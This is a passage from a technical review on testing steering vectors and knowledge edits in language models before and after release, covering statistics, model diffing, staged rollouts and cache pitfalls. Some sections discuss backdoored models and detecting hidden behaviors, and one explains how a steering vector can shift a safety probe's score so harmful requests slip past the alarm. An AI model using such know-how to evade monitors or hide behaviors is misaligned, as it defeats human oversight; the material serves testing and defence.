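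In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered seven behaviors up and down in four models, choosing strengths that kept losses on three general benchmarks within a set limit, and then tested those strengths on fresh questions. With a limit of one percentage point, only 9 of 24 settings still had the intended effect and stayed within the limit, compared with 40 of 55 with a limit of three points. Some settings may have failed only because the whole margin of error had to stay within the limit.

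### Exact checks

The simplest oracle is a check that a program can run, such as whether an answer matches the expected option or contains valid JSON. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses such checks to compare the Python code that two models write. It runs unit tests on the code, scans it for problems such as syntax errors and missing imports, and measures its performance.

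Regression tests on several kinds of model update found that the generated code got worse. Fine-tuning on other programming languages increased syntax errors by up to 12%, and merging a coding model with a general-purpose one reduced correctness by up to 18%. GPT-4o was up to 50% worse than GPT-3.5-turbo at handling missing imports. Code from GPT-4o-mini was 80% worse on execution time than code from GPT-4o, which a test of correctness alone would not show.

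Exact checks cover only what somebody thought to check, so code can pass its unit tests and still fail on other inputs. Exact checks can also be too strict. If a politeness vector adds a friendly opening to a JSON answer, the format check will fail, which is a real fault if another program reads the answer but not if a person does.

### Metamorphic relations

Many prompts have no single right answer to check against. Testers can instead check a metamorphic relation, which is a rule about how the answers to two related prompts should compare. For instance, a typo should not change whether a model classifies a film review as positive, but inserting "not" often should.

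*Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) applies ten such relations to successive versions of text classifiers. The tool creates the pairs of inputs once and reuses them for every version. To compare two versions, it measures how often each satisfies a relation, using only examples whose original form both versions classify correctly. If the rate drops too far, the tool reports a regression and, for the more serious relations, blocks the release.

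The Alteron pilot used four versions of BERT-type classifiers, which are older and much smaller than current chatbots. Each version came from the one before it by retraining, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) or storing the weights less precisely. Alteron flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, and 11 of them were serious enough to block a release. All 16 involved superficial changes to the input, such as typos, capital letters or extra spaces. In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%, but the share of answers unchanged by added spaces fell from 69% to 45%.

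One relation for an edited model could require it to still refuse a harmful request when the request is written in capitals. Another could require the model to give the same name in answer to "Who is the chief executive?" and "Who runs the company?" after the change of chief executive from Lang to Ruiz.

A model can satisfy these relations and still be wrong. For example, a model that refuses every request passes every test that requires two answers to match. Alteron also uses only examples that both versions get right, so it leaves out negative flips on the original inputs, which a team has to count separately.

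### LLM judges

A person or another language model usually has to judge qualities such as tone and helpfulness. Judge models can agree closely with people. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), scores from a panel of three judges correlated at 0.93 with human scores on 180 answers. But a judge may agree with people about one behavior and not another, so a team needs to check its judge against people on each behavior it plans to measure.

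Judges can also miss small but important details. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) tested AI agents with both a judge model and rules that detect changes such as a leaked document. Their results seldom differed, but when they did, the judge had wrongly rated the agent's work as safe. Where a program can check for a failure directly, it should, even if a judge also grades the answer.

### From test results to a release decision

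In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose writing the limits down as a "production contract", with a separate limit for each type of risk so that a gain in one can't hide a loss in another. An automatic gate holds back any update that breaks the contract until someone reviews it. In their example of a coding assistant, more than 95% of the database code must pass its tests, every JSON answer must be valid, and there must be no security violations.

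They tried the idea with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Structured output changed most between models. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its answers in extra metadata. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. They took this as a sign of an unannounced change to the service, but it could have been chance, since some prompts passed on one run and failed on another. They chose their thresholds by intuition and left open how to calibrate them.

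ReCatcher and Alteron test new versions of a model, and the proposals for contracts and regulated software are also mainly about version changes. Frozen prompts, paired comparisons and written limits can be used for inference-time edits with little change. Edits make some of the work easier, because the developer can run the original and edited models on the same server on the same day. Sheng and Lu could use some signals of likely regressions only when both versions had matching tokens or internal vectors of the same length. Steering, head ablation and knowledge edits meet these conditions because they don't change the tokens or the vector length.

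Choosing the oracle is harder because developers make an edit to change the model's behavior. A brevity vector should alter nearly every answer, so the oracle must accept shorter answers but reject ones that leave out a necessary warning. Zhou recommends checking whether each answer still meets its requirements rather than whether its wording is the same, which matters even more for edits.

### Separating regressions from noise

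A score can change because the model gives different answers when it runs again, or because the test happens to include questions that the edit affects unusually strongly or weakly. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these prediction noise and data noise. With $N$ questions and $K$ answers per question from each model, the standard error of the average difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{data}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{pred}}^2 / K}{N}}$$

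Here $\sigma_{\text{data}}$ is how much the edit's true effect varies between questions, and $\sigma_{\text{pred}}$ is how much the measured difference on one question varies between runs. Wang found that $\sigma_{\text{pred}}$ is usually larger in paired comparisons, so averaging repeated answers to each question considerably reduces the total noise.

For example, with 1,000 questions, $\sigma_{\text{data}} = 0.2$ and $\sigma_{\text{pred}} = 0.5$, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points with one answer per question and 0.9 with five. Asking 5,000 different questions once each would reduce it to 0.8. Repeated answers are most useful when good test questions are scarce, or when the developer wants to know whether a particular answer has become less reliable.

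To detect changes on single questions, *Beyond the Mean* (2026) adapts a method that psychologists use to decide whether a patient has really changed. The method divides the change by its expected error and treats the change as reliable if the ratio is above 1.96. Suppose the unedited model answers a question correctly in 18 of 20 runs. If the edited model is correct in 12 of 20, the ratio is about 2.3, which suggests a real change. If it is correct in 15, the ratio is about 1.3, which is below the threshold.

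Running both models on the same questions also makes the comparison more sensitive. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) compares paired right-or-wrong answers with McNemar's test, which only uses questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If an edit has no overall effect, these answers are as likely to change from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

Suppose accuracy on 1,000 questions falls from 90.0% to 88.2%, with 30 right answers turning wrong and 12 wrong answers turning right. Forty-two coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 0.8% of the time. If the developer had tested each model on a different 1,000 questions, a gap that large would arise by chance about 20% of the time. McNemar's test, which compares the two kinds of flip, detects only net change, so the developer should also check whether the total number of flips exceeds the number expected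 without the edit.

### False alarms in hundreds of comparisons

A suite with 500 comparisons, each at the usual 5% level, will produce about 25 false alarms even if the edit changes nothing. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Ong and colleagues used on their cross-effect matrix, reduces them. Each comparison has a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the edit had no effect. The developer sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

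$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

and flags the first $k$ comparisons. With 500 comparisons, the limit is 0.0001 for the smallest p-value, 0.001 for the tenth and 0.004 for the fortieth. If the procedure flags 40 comparisons, about two of them are likely to be false alarms.

*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* uses the stricter Holm correction, which limits the chance of even one false alarm. Holm's threshold for the fortieth p-value would be about 0.00011. The correction makes sense when each alarm takes a lot of work to investigate, but it misses more real regressions.

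Correcting for multiple comparisons can hide regressions in the most important behaviors. If an edit weakens refusals slightly, the change might be statistically significant on its own but not after a correction that also covers 499 checks of style and formatting. Missing a regression in refusals is worse than a false alarm, because the regression reaches users and a false alarm only requires another test run. It is better to choose a few critical behaviors in advance and analyze them separately.

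### When nothing fails

A clean test result doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an edited model passes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, and even then a service that answers a million requests a day could still average up to 100 failures daily.

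*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that tests of 2,000 answers per model typically find no failures. The rule of three then gives both models the same upper limit on the failure rate, 0.15%, so the tests don't show whether the change made failures rarer or more common. The paper instead makes failures more common by reversing the change that fine-tuning made to the model's logits, then estimates the rare rates from the failures counted there. Developers could try something similar by changing a steering vector's strength until failures become common, but Bas and Novak's results suggest caution, because most traits they steered first grew stronger and then faded as the strength increased.

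The trials also have to be independent. Running ten prompts 3,000 times each gives 30,000 answers but little evidence about how the model would handle an eleventh prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that failures were concentrated in a small share of prompts. When it sampled three answers for each combination of prompt and model, 81.7% of combinations had no failures. Three answers without a failure are weak evidence that a model handles a prompt reliably, because a prompt that fails 10% of the time would still give that result 73% of the time.

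Sometimes a team can't run enough trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that, for any fixed budget, some failure rates are too low for a test that finds no failures to be informative. A stricter oracle that also counts borderline answers can partly help. Borderline answers are more common than serious failures, so an increase in them is easier to detect, but it may not mean that serious failures have increased too.

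### Why multiple-choice scores can miss damage

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues used steering to try to switch off backdoors (hidden behaviors that a trigger activates) in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

Multiple-choice tests can miss damage that shows up in written answers, partly because they often need only a single token. The software compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D and marks the answer correct if the right letter is the most likely of the four, even if the model has become likely to write nonsense after it. In a written answer, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors can build up. If steering gave every token a 0.1% chance of sending the answer off course, this would happen in 0.1% of one-token answers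 and 63% of 1,000-token answers.

In Raj's study, edit strengths that kept multiple-choice losses within three points lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of math word problems that require written solutions, by 10.2 points on average. The GSM8K test used only 64 questions per model, so the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases. In a separate test of written answers, 12 of the 288 sets of answers, all from Llama 3.1, included some that did not end within 4,096 tokens, a failure that a multiple-choice test could not have revealed.

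Multiple-choice and written-answer tests can also give different results on whether steering works at all. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, a refusal vector strongly increased refusal on multiple-choice questions but not in written answers. A vector for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, increased sycophancy in written answers but not on multiple-choice questions. Multiple-choice questions are suitable for a quick first screen, but the final suite should use the kind of answers the product gives its users.

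### A release plan with a fixed budget

Suppose a company wants to add a brevity vector to a customer support assistant and can generate and grade at most 50,000 answers. Its test library covers 100 behaviors. The company considers five of them critical: refusing harmful requests, refusing them even when they include a jailbreak, protecting customer data, stating the refund policy correctly, and producing valid JSON. Each critical behavior has 3,000 prompts, and each of the other 95 has 100.

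The team fixes the vector and its strength, then sends every prompt to both the unedited and the edited model.

| Part of the suite | Prompts | Answers per prompt from each model | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five critical behaviors | 15,000 | 1 | 30,000 |
| The 20 other behaviors most at risk, according to a forecast | 1,400 | 5 | 14,000 |
| A random sample from the remaining 75 behaviors | 600 | 5 | 6,000 |

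If the edited model has no failures on a critical behavior, its failure rate is below 0.1% by the rule of three. A single failure raises that limit to about 0.16%. If the contract requires fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers to leak customer data, this plan can't show that the model complies, because the edited model alone would need to give 30,000 answers without a leak. Where the unedited model already fails fairly often, as it may with jailbreaks, the team should use McNemar's test to check whether the edit raised the failure rate.

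To choose the next 20 behaviors to test, the team could use the propagation forecaster, the average side effects of vectors it has already measured, or a quick trial that uses a little of the budget. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) groups similar tests into slices, runs a few tests from each slice on the changed system, and ranks the slices by how likely they are to have regressed. This ranking beat a random order at every budget tried, but the evaluation covered only AI agents that fix software bugs. For each of the 20 behaviors, the team uses 70 of the 100 prompts and keeps the other 30 to recheck any regression that remains after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

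The random sample shows regressions that the forecast missed. Sheng and Lu found that no single signal was best at predicting regressions across tasks and model updates, so a ranking that worked for one edit may fail for the next. The team might count a prompt as a regression if the unedited model gets it right in all five runs and the edited model in at most one of five. At most 0.7% of unaffected prompts would meet this definition by chance.

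If 12% of the forecast's prompts regress but only 2% of the random ones do, the forecast is a good guide to what to test. The other 75 behaviors still matter, because 2% of their 7,500 prompts is about 150 regressions, plausibly between 90 and 260. Chance could account for up to about 50 of them. If the random prompts regress almost as often as the forecast's, the ranking is of little use, and the team should test those 75 behaviors more thoroughly before release.

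If the edit fails and the team lowers its strength, the test prompts have helped choose the new version. Raj's results on fresh questions show why that version needs to be tested on prompts that weren't used to choose it. The team should set some aside for each critical behavior before starting.

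## Finding changes that no test was written for

A regression suite covers only the behaviors that somebody thought to test. Suppose an edited model starts adding remarks about Albanian politics to film biographies. Few people would think to test for that, and checks of the format and the actor's birth date would still pass.

Something similar happened to Llama 3 8B after ten knowledge edits. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues discovered it by comparing the edited and unedited models' outputs, without deciding beforehand what to look for (*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, 2026).

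### From paired answers to tested differences

The comparison runs in six steps:

1. The software sorts a bank of prompts into groups on similar topics.
2. Both models answer every prompt under the same settings, in at most 112 tokens. Some prompts in each group are for finding differences and the rest are for testing them.
3. GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model in one group and describes in about 100 words how their content differs. This description is the hypothesis.
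4. A cheaper model, the discriminator, reads the hypothesis and one new answer. It doesn't know which model wrote the answer, and rates from 0 to 100 how well it fits the description of the unedited model. It does this for 80 to 400 answers, half from each model.
5. The software applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across all the hypotheses from a prompt bank and keeps those that pass.
6. GPT-5 summarizes the surviving hypotheses as a list of themes.

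Pope and colleagues used three prompt banks. Persona has 135 sets of statements, each set about one trait or opinion, and the model is asked whether it would say them. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. BOLD has the openings of 23,679 Wikipedia sentences for the model to complete. The prompts in the three banks are divided into 135, 15 and 50 groups respectively, which produce 200 hypotheses for each pair of models.

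The score for a hypothesis is its AUC, the probability that a random answer from the unedited model gets a higher rating than a random answer from the edited one. Guessing gives 0.5. With $N$ ratings, the lowest AUC that counts as significant is roughly

$$0.5 + \frac{z}{\sqrt{3N}}$$

where $z$ depends on how strict the test is. For the knowledge edits, $N$ was 200 and about 41 of the 135 persona hypotheses passed. The correction then works out at a 1.5% threshold for the weakest of them, so $z$ is about 2.2 and the limit is 0.59. A difference can therefore pass even if the discriminator puts two answers in the right order only 59% of the time.

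API calls cost about $0.09 per hypothesis, or around $20 for all 200 hypotheses about the knowledge edits. This excludes the computing time needed to generate between 16,000 and 82,000 answers for each prompt bank.

### Planted differences and real ones

To check that the pipeline finds real differences, Pope and colleagues instructed a Gemini model to answer as someone with a particular trait, such as an interest in music or a belief in gun rights, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They tested each of the 36 traits four times, using only prompts about the other 35 traits to find the difference.

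An AI judge found at least one hypothesis that matched the planted trait in every run and, on average, in 65% of the prompt groups. The judge agreed with two human raters 77% and 83% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. However, one match in 35 is an easy standard to meet. The instruction also changed the answers a great deal (the average AUC was 0.94), so these results provide little evidence about subtle edits.

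The real cases were smaller changes. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs.

| Change to the model | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3 8B with ten ROME edits | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Llama 2 7B trained to forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

Only the ROME edits are inference-time edits, but the other two cases help show what the method can detect. The reasoning model wrote step-by-step analyses, as expected, and also rejected harmful and deceptive ideas more consistently than the original. Its probability of agreeing with statements about narcissism rose by only 0.04. The discriminator still distinguished the two models on these statements with an AUC of 0.90, because the reasoning model analyzed statements that the original had bluntly endorsed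 or rejected.

The pipeline found no differences on Persona for the Harry Potter model, which is reassuring because a method prone to reporting false differences would probably have reported some there. A team can check for false differences more directly by running the pipeline on two sets of answers from the same unedited model.

On BOLD, the Harry Potter model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong. This damage appeared on prompts about religious groups and psychology careers, and none of the hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter. The effect was mild (the highest AUC was 0.644), but a team that had used only Persona would have concluded that nothing had changed.

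### Ten edits and a drift toward Albania

The ten ROME edits changed facts such as when a Soviet missile entered service and where the theater director Abel Seyler lived when he died, which was changed to Tirana, Albania. The edits worked well by the usual measure, raising accuracy on the edited facts from 36% to 98%. They changed the model's probability of answering "yes" to persona statements by only about 0.015 on average.

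The edited model's written answers had changed much more. It often turned an open prompt into a questionnaire, with rating scales or multiple-choice options, and it drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union. On one group of BOLD prompts about entertainers, where the AUC was 0.877, it recast the entertainers as exiles, prisoners and assassination victims.

ROME's leakage formula could explain this, because any part of the Tirana edit that leaked into unrelated text would pull that text toward Albania. Pope and colleagues also suspect spillover from the edited facts, and suggest that the questionnaires come from the question format of the edits.

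The evidence is weaker for the most worrying theme, that the edited model was readier to justify harm or deception. The hypothesis that the edited model treats deception as a useful tool had an AUC of 0.583 on statements about being dishonest in a good cause, and only 0.523 on other topics. The hypotheses also combine several differences. If one mentions both questionnaires and deception, the discriminator could identify the edited model from the questionnaires alone, so the hypothesis could pass even if its claim about deception were false. The final list of themes was not itself statistically tested, so a team that sees "justifies harm" on it would need to write a separate test for that.

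Bundling and repetition also mean that 41 validated hypotheses are not 41 side effects. In one run, 32 persona hypotheses supported the questionnaire theme.

### Do ten sequential edits represent careful practice?

Pope and colleagues applied ROME ten times in a row, which is a small number of edits for a product that has to keep its facts current. Writing the facts as one MEMIT batch can avoid some of the damage that builds up from repeated ROME edits, and AlphaEdit preserved general language scores through 3,000 edits.

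An ordinary check of whether facts about similar subjects stayed the same would also have given a warning. The ten edits averaged 0.80 out of 1 on this check, and only five scored 1. A careful team would have investigated the other five before release.

The experiment is good evidence that yes-or-no scores can miss serious damage, but we can learn little from it about how much damage a careful edit does. It compares the models only after all ten edits, so one bad edit could have caused most of the drift. Running the pipeline after each edit, and again on a batch of edits made with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, would show whether one did and how much damage careful edits do, for a few hundred dollars in API calls.

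### Where the pipeline is blind

This method is likely to miss rare behavior. If an edited model does something harmful in 1% of its answers, GPT-5 has an 18% chance of seeing even one example among the 20 answers it reads. Even if GPT-5 notices the behavior, only about one of the 100 edited answers in the blind test will show it, which is too few to pass the test. The method also cannot detect problems that develop late in a long reply or over a conversation, because it uses short answers and single-turn prompts.

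The result also depends on which model is used as the discriminator. When Pope and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other discriminators, the number of validated hypotheses for the knowledge edits fell from 29 per prompt bank to 14 with one and 17 with the other. All three discriminators ranked the three cases in the same order, so the counts are more useful for comparing edits than as totals.

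The pipeline cannot predict side effects before an edit is made, because it needs thousands of answers from the edited model. It is best suited to the one or two candidate edits that pass the regression suite. Any difference it finds can then become a permanent test.

### VibeCheck and the trouble with spotting falsehoods

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system that also has a language model read answers and propose differences. It calls these differences "vibes" and writes each as a scale, such as formal to friendly. Two judge models compare the two answers to each prompt and decide which is further along the scale. Each judge does this twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and a verdict that depends on the order counts as a tie. The system drops vibes on which the judges disagree too much or the compared models barely differ. It then looks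 for new vibes in the pairs of answers that it could not tell apart using the existing ones.

On conversations with Llama-3-70B and GPT-4, VibeCheck's vibes were 80% accurate at identifying which model wrote an answer and 61% accurate at predicting which answer users preferred. Predicting preferences helps to separate the changes from an edit that users care about from the ones they don't. But VibeCheck uses fixed cut-offs and doesn't correct for multiple tests, so Pope and colleagues' method protects better against false alarms.

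Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck's findings with those of 200 people who had read answers by ChatGPT and by humans. VibeCheck found most of the same differences but missed that ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts. The researchers attribute this to the GPT model that proposed the vibes, which also makes up facts at times. A model comparing answers will detect a new tone more easily than a plausible false date, so the suite still needs its tests of factual accuracy.

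*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that reading answers was competitive with a more elaborate method that uses sparse autoencoders. Its 1,000 prompts came from real conversations with chatbots. If a company has its users' permission to use their prompts, those prompts are better than Persona or BOLD for finding the changes its users will meet.

### Amplifying the difference between two models

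For rare behavior, it helps to exaggerate the edit. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) does this with the logits, the model's next-token scores. At every step, the software runs both models on the same text and chooses the next token from

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}})$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the amount of exaggeration and is unrelated to steering strength. If an edit multiplies the odds of one token over another by some factor, the formula multiplies the new odds by that factor raised to the power $\alpha$. For example, if an edit raises the odds of a harmful opening from one in a million to one in 10,000, the factor is 100. With $\alpha = 1$, the amplified odds are about one in 100, and a few hundred answers should be enough to see the behavior.

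Goodfire tested amplification on Llama 3.2 1B after training it on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. Amplification raised the rate of harmful answers to an unrelated question about a marriage from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30. When a model with a backdoor was run without its trigger, amplification raised the rate of the hidden response from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50.

A team can use these rates to decide what to look for, but not to estimate how often users would see the behavior. If $\alpha$ is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Amplification also exaggerates the intended effect. With a brevity vector, the amplified answers might be only a few words long, leaving little room for any other change to appear.

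*Diff Mining* (2026) uses differences in logits more directly. It lists the tokens whose logits are higher in a fine-tuned model than in the original, and it can separate them by topic when training covered two subjects. For the ten ROME edits, "Albania" might well have appeared near the top of such a list.

### Comparing the models' internals

Model diffing is the search for differences between two neural networks. Anthropic compares it to the "diff" tool that programmers use to review an update, which shows them only the lines that changed, perhaps 50 out of a million. Most of this research examines fine-tuned models, where nobody knows what the training changed.

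In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original. The comparison helped an auditor use the weights to find hidden behaviors, including backdoors. It also suggested that most of the unlearning methods they tested hide dangerous knowledge rather than remove it, which the models' answers alone might not reveal. The approach relies on neurons being readable. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they report that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

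Nobody yet knows which internal method is best. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), researchers had tested the methods on different models and with different metrics. The paper puts several of them into a common form, so that each turns differences in activations or weights into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, a good method should put "whale" at the top of the list.

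With a steering vector, the two models have identical weights, so comparing weights finds nothing.

| What the method compares | Steering vector | Knowledge edit |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers (Pope and colleagues, VibeCheck) | Works | Works |
| Logits (Goodfire, *Diff Mining*) | Should work | Should work |
| Activations | Useful only after the steered layer | Useful only after the edited layer |
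| Weights | Finds nothing | Finds the edit itself |

The logit methods need only the two sets of scores, which a developer can get by running the model with and without the vector. Published tests of these methods used fine-tuned models, so their value for steering is still a reasonable guess. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that amplifies differences in logits and another that analyzes differences in weights, but only the first could be tried on a steered model.

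On the same text, activations with and without steering differ at the steered layer only by the vector the developer added. Differences at later layers are more informative because they include the vector's effects on the network's computation. Comparing how strongly each neuron fires with and without steering could show which concepts the vector introduces.

Comparing weights is most useful to people who download a model that someone else has edited. Someone who makes a knowledge edit already has the matrix that the comparison would give them. Harabor and colleagues count over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has removed the refusal direction, and they ask how a user could tell if a backdoor had also been inserted. If the only change was to remove one direction $u$, every edited matrix should differ from the original $W$ by $-uu^\top W$.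 A departure from this that is too large to be rounding error is a reason to look further.

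## Releasing an edit in stages and watching it in use

Regression suites and model comparisons use prompts that the team has collected, but users will send others. Software teams limit this risk by releasing a change gradually and keeping a quick way to withdraw it.

### Shadow runs, canary releases and A/B tests

In a shadow run, the server sends a copy of each live request to the edited model, but users see only the unedited model's answer. This protects users from bad answers by the edited model, though the team pays to generate a second answer. If the model can use tools, the shadow copy must not run them for real, or it might place the same order twice. A shadow run also can't show how the edited model would handle a whole conversation, because the user's next message responds to the unedited model's answer.

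A canary release applies the edit to a small share of live traffic, such as 1%, and compares it with the rest. If errors or complaints rise, the team withdraws the edit before most users encounter it. An A/B test also splits the traffic, but its purpose is to find out which version works better, so it usually needs larger groups. Both work best if the team keeps each conversation on one version. Otherwise edited and unedited answers mix in the same conversation, and the team can't tell which caused a later problem.

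Steering suits both feature flags, which switch a change on or off while the software is running, and rollbacks, which return the software to its previous version. *EasySteer* lets each request specify its own vectors, strengths and conditions, so one server can run the edited and unedited models side by side. In its tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, steering all 28 layers reduced tokens generated per second by 12.3% for short answers and 6.5% for long ones. A flag can also control head ablation, but a knowledge edit is harder to switch on or off for single requests.

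### When a canary sees three affected requests

Suppose a gated edit affects 0.03% of traffic on a service with a million requests a day. A 1% canary receives 10,000 requests a day, about three of which the edit affects. If the edit lowered satisfaction on those three by 20 percentage points, the canary's average would fall by 0.006 points, too little to notice. Checking the affected answers directly is better but slow. By the rule of three, the team needs 300 affected answers in a row without a failure to put the failure rate below 1%, which would take 100 days.

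Sampling from the requests that trigger the edit is much faster. The software runs the gate on all the traffic and finds about 300 matching requests a day. If a random half of them get the edit, the team has its 300 edited answers in two days, with as many unedited ones for comparison. Half is a lot of exposure for an untested edit, so the team should first do a shadow run on the matching requests. It should also check how many users the requests come from, since 300 requests from one user would be little evidence of how the edit affects anyone else.

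If the edit is a safeguard, withholding it from half the matching requests leaves those requests unprotected. The team can instead reverse the shadow run by sending users the edited answers and keeping the unedited ones for comparison.

The edit should not affect the other 9,997 requests in every 10,000 if the gate is exactly zero for them and the server keeps edited and unedited requests apart.

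### Steering that stays in the cache

For each token, an attention head computes a key, which helps determine how strongly later tokens attend to it, and a value, which holds the information passed to them. Servers store both in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid processing the whole text again for every new token. If the software adds a steering vector at layer 16, it changes the keys and values in later layers. Switching the vector off partway through an answer doesn't change the keys and values already in the cache, so they still affect the tokens that follow.

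Editing the cache alone can steer a model. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes changing the cached keys and values once, after the prompt, to influence the rest of the answer.

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompt-Activation Duality* that stored steering can build up over a conversation. They gave Qwen2.5-7B various personas and measured how coherence changed from turn to turn. Their project page, *Improving Activation Steering*, reports an average change of −18.6 with ordinary steering, even when individual answers looked good. Coherence did not decline this way when a prompt controlled the persona, so the length of the conversation alone does not explain the drop.

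Their alternative makes smaller changes inside the attention layers and decides at each token whether to apply them. It reduced the decline to −1.9 and raised expression of the persona at the tenth turn from 78.0% to 93.1%. But it differs from ordinary steering in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the damage came from the cache. Reprocessing the earlier text without the vector before each turn would isolate the cache's effect. Whatever the cause, a shadow run of single answers would not reveal the problem.

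*Present but Rescaled* (Pinto, 2026) reprocessed the transcript at every turn to rule out this contamination in a study of tool-using agents. Steering calibrated in single-turn chat still worked in the agents, but the size of its effect changed. A steering strength that passed a canary release in a chat product therefore needs testing again before an agent uses it.

### Could steering reach someone else's request?

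Many requests begin with the same text, such as an operator's standing instructions, so servers save time by sharing the cached keys and values for it. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the program determines what to share by dividing the text into blocks and labeling each with a hash, a kind of fingerprint, computed from the block's tokens and all the tokens before it. The hash can also include the identity of a LoRA adapter (a small trained addition to the weights), a hash of any image, and an optional "salt" that the operator chooses.

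The documentation doesn't list steering vectors among these ingredients. If the software steers one request's prompt and an unsteered request begins with the same text, the two would have the same hash, and the unsteered request could reuse steered keys and values. A steered request could also reuse unsteered ones, which would make its edit weaker than the one the team tested. This is an inference from the documentation, not an observed failure, and a steering plug-in may have its own protection against it.

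A team can check by clearing the cache and sending the same long prompt twice, first with steering and then without. The second answer should match the model's unsteered answer from an empty cache, apart from normal variation between runs. If it doesn't, giving each edit its own salt should keep the caches separate. vLLM offers salts to protect privacy between customers, so using them to separate edits is also an inference, but it relies on the same mechanism.

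Requests with and without an edit can safely share cached blocks when the edit begins after the shared text. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) describes an adapter that takes effect only from a chosen point in the prompt, so requests with and without it can reuse each other's cached blocks from before that point. A steering vector that starts after the standing instructions should allow the same reuse.

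The danger with knowledge edits is that the server may reuse cached keys and values computed with the old weights. The vLLM contributor aoshen02 (2026) reported in *Wire reset_cache cascade end-to-end* that resetting the cache after a weight update cleared the server's own copy but not an external one, so the next request could silently read results from the previous weights. The project adopted a fix in May 2026. The report concerned further training and other weight updates, but a knowledge edit would presumably cause the same fault, as would undoing the edit by restoring the original matrix, because both change the weights.

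### Probes and model versions that no longer match

Some operators use probes as safety monitors. If a linear probe reads direction $r$ at the layer where the software adds a steering vector, its score for an activation $x$ becomes

$$r \cdot (x + \alpha u) = r \cdot x + \alpha\,(r \cdot u)$$

Suppose the probe raises an alarm above 2.0 and the vector shifts every score by −0.5. A harmful request that used to score 2.3 now scores 1.8 and no longer raises an alarm. At the layer where the vector is added, the team can calculate the shift and correct the threshold. At later layers the network has transformed the vector, so the team has to measure the error or retrain the probe.

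The activations may also be unlike anything in the probe's training data. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) argue that generally no text prompt can produce the activations that steering creates. A probe trained on ordinary prompts is therefore likely to misread them, but this evidence is indirect. A direct test would run the probe on labelled harmful and harmless requests with the edit on and off, then compare missed detections and false alarms. A deployed model could plausibly combine steering with such a probe, since IBM's *vLLM.hook*, the current version of Ko and Chen's plug-in, supports both steering and safety checks that read the model's internals.

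A new model version can break an edit altogether. A steering vector is a list of numbers that has meaning only for the activations it came from. If the new model's residual stream has a different length, the software will report an error. If the length is the same, the vector may load normally but push in a direction that means something else in the new model. This is also an inference, though Raedler and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed what a vector suppressed, which supports it. The safest rule is for the server to reject any vector whose recorded model version differs from the one it is running.

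### How faulty updates passed their tests

Documented failures of steering or knowledge edits in deployed models are hard to find. OpenAI and Anthropic have explained in detail how faulty changes reached their users, but neither company attributed those incidents to such edits.

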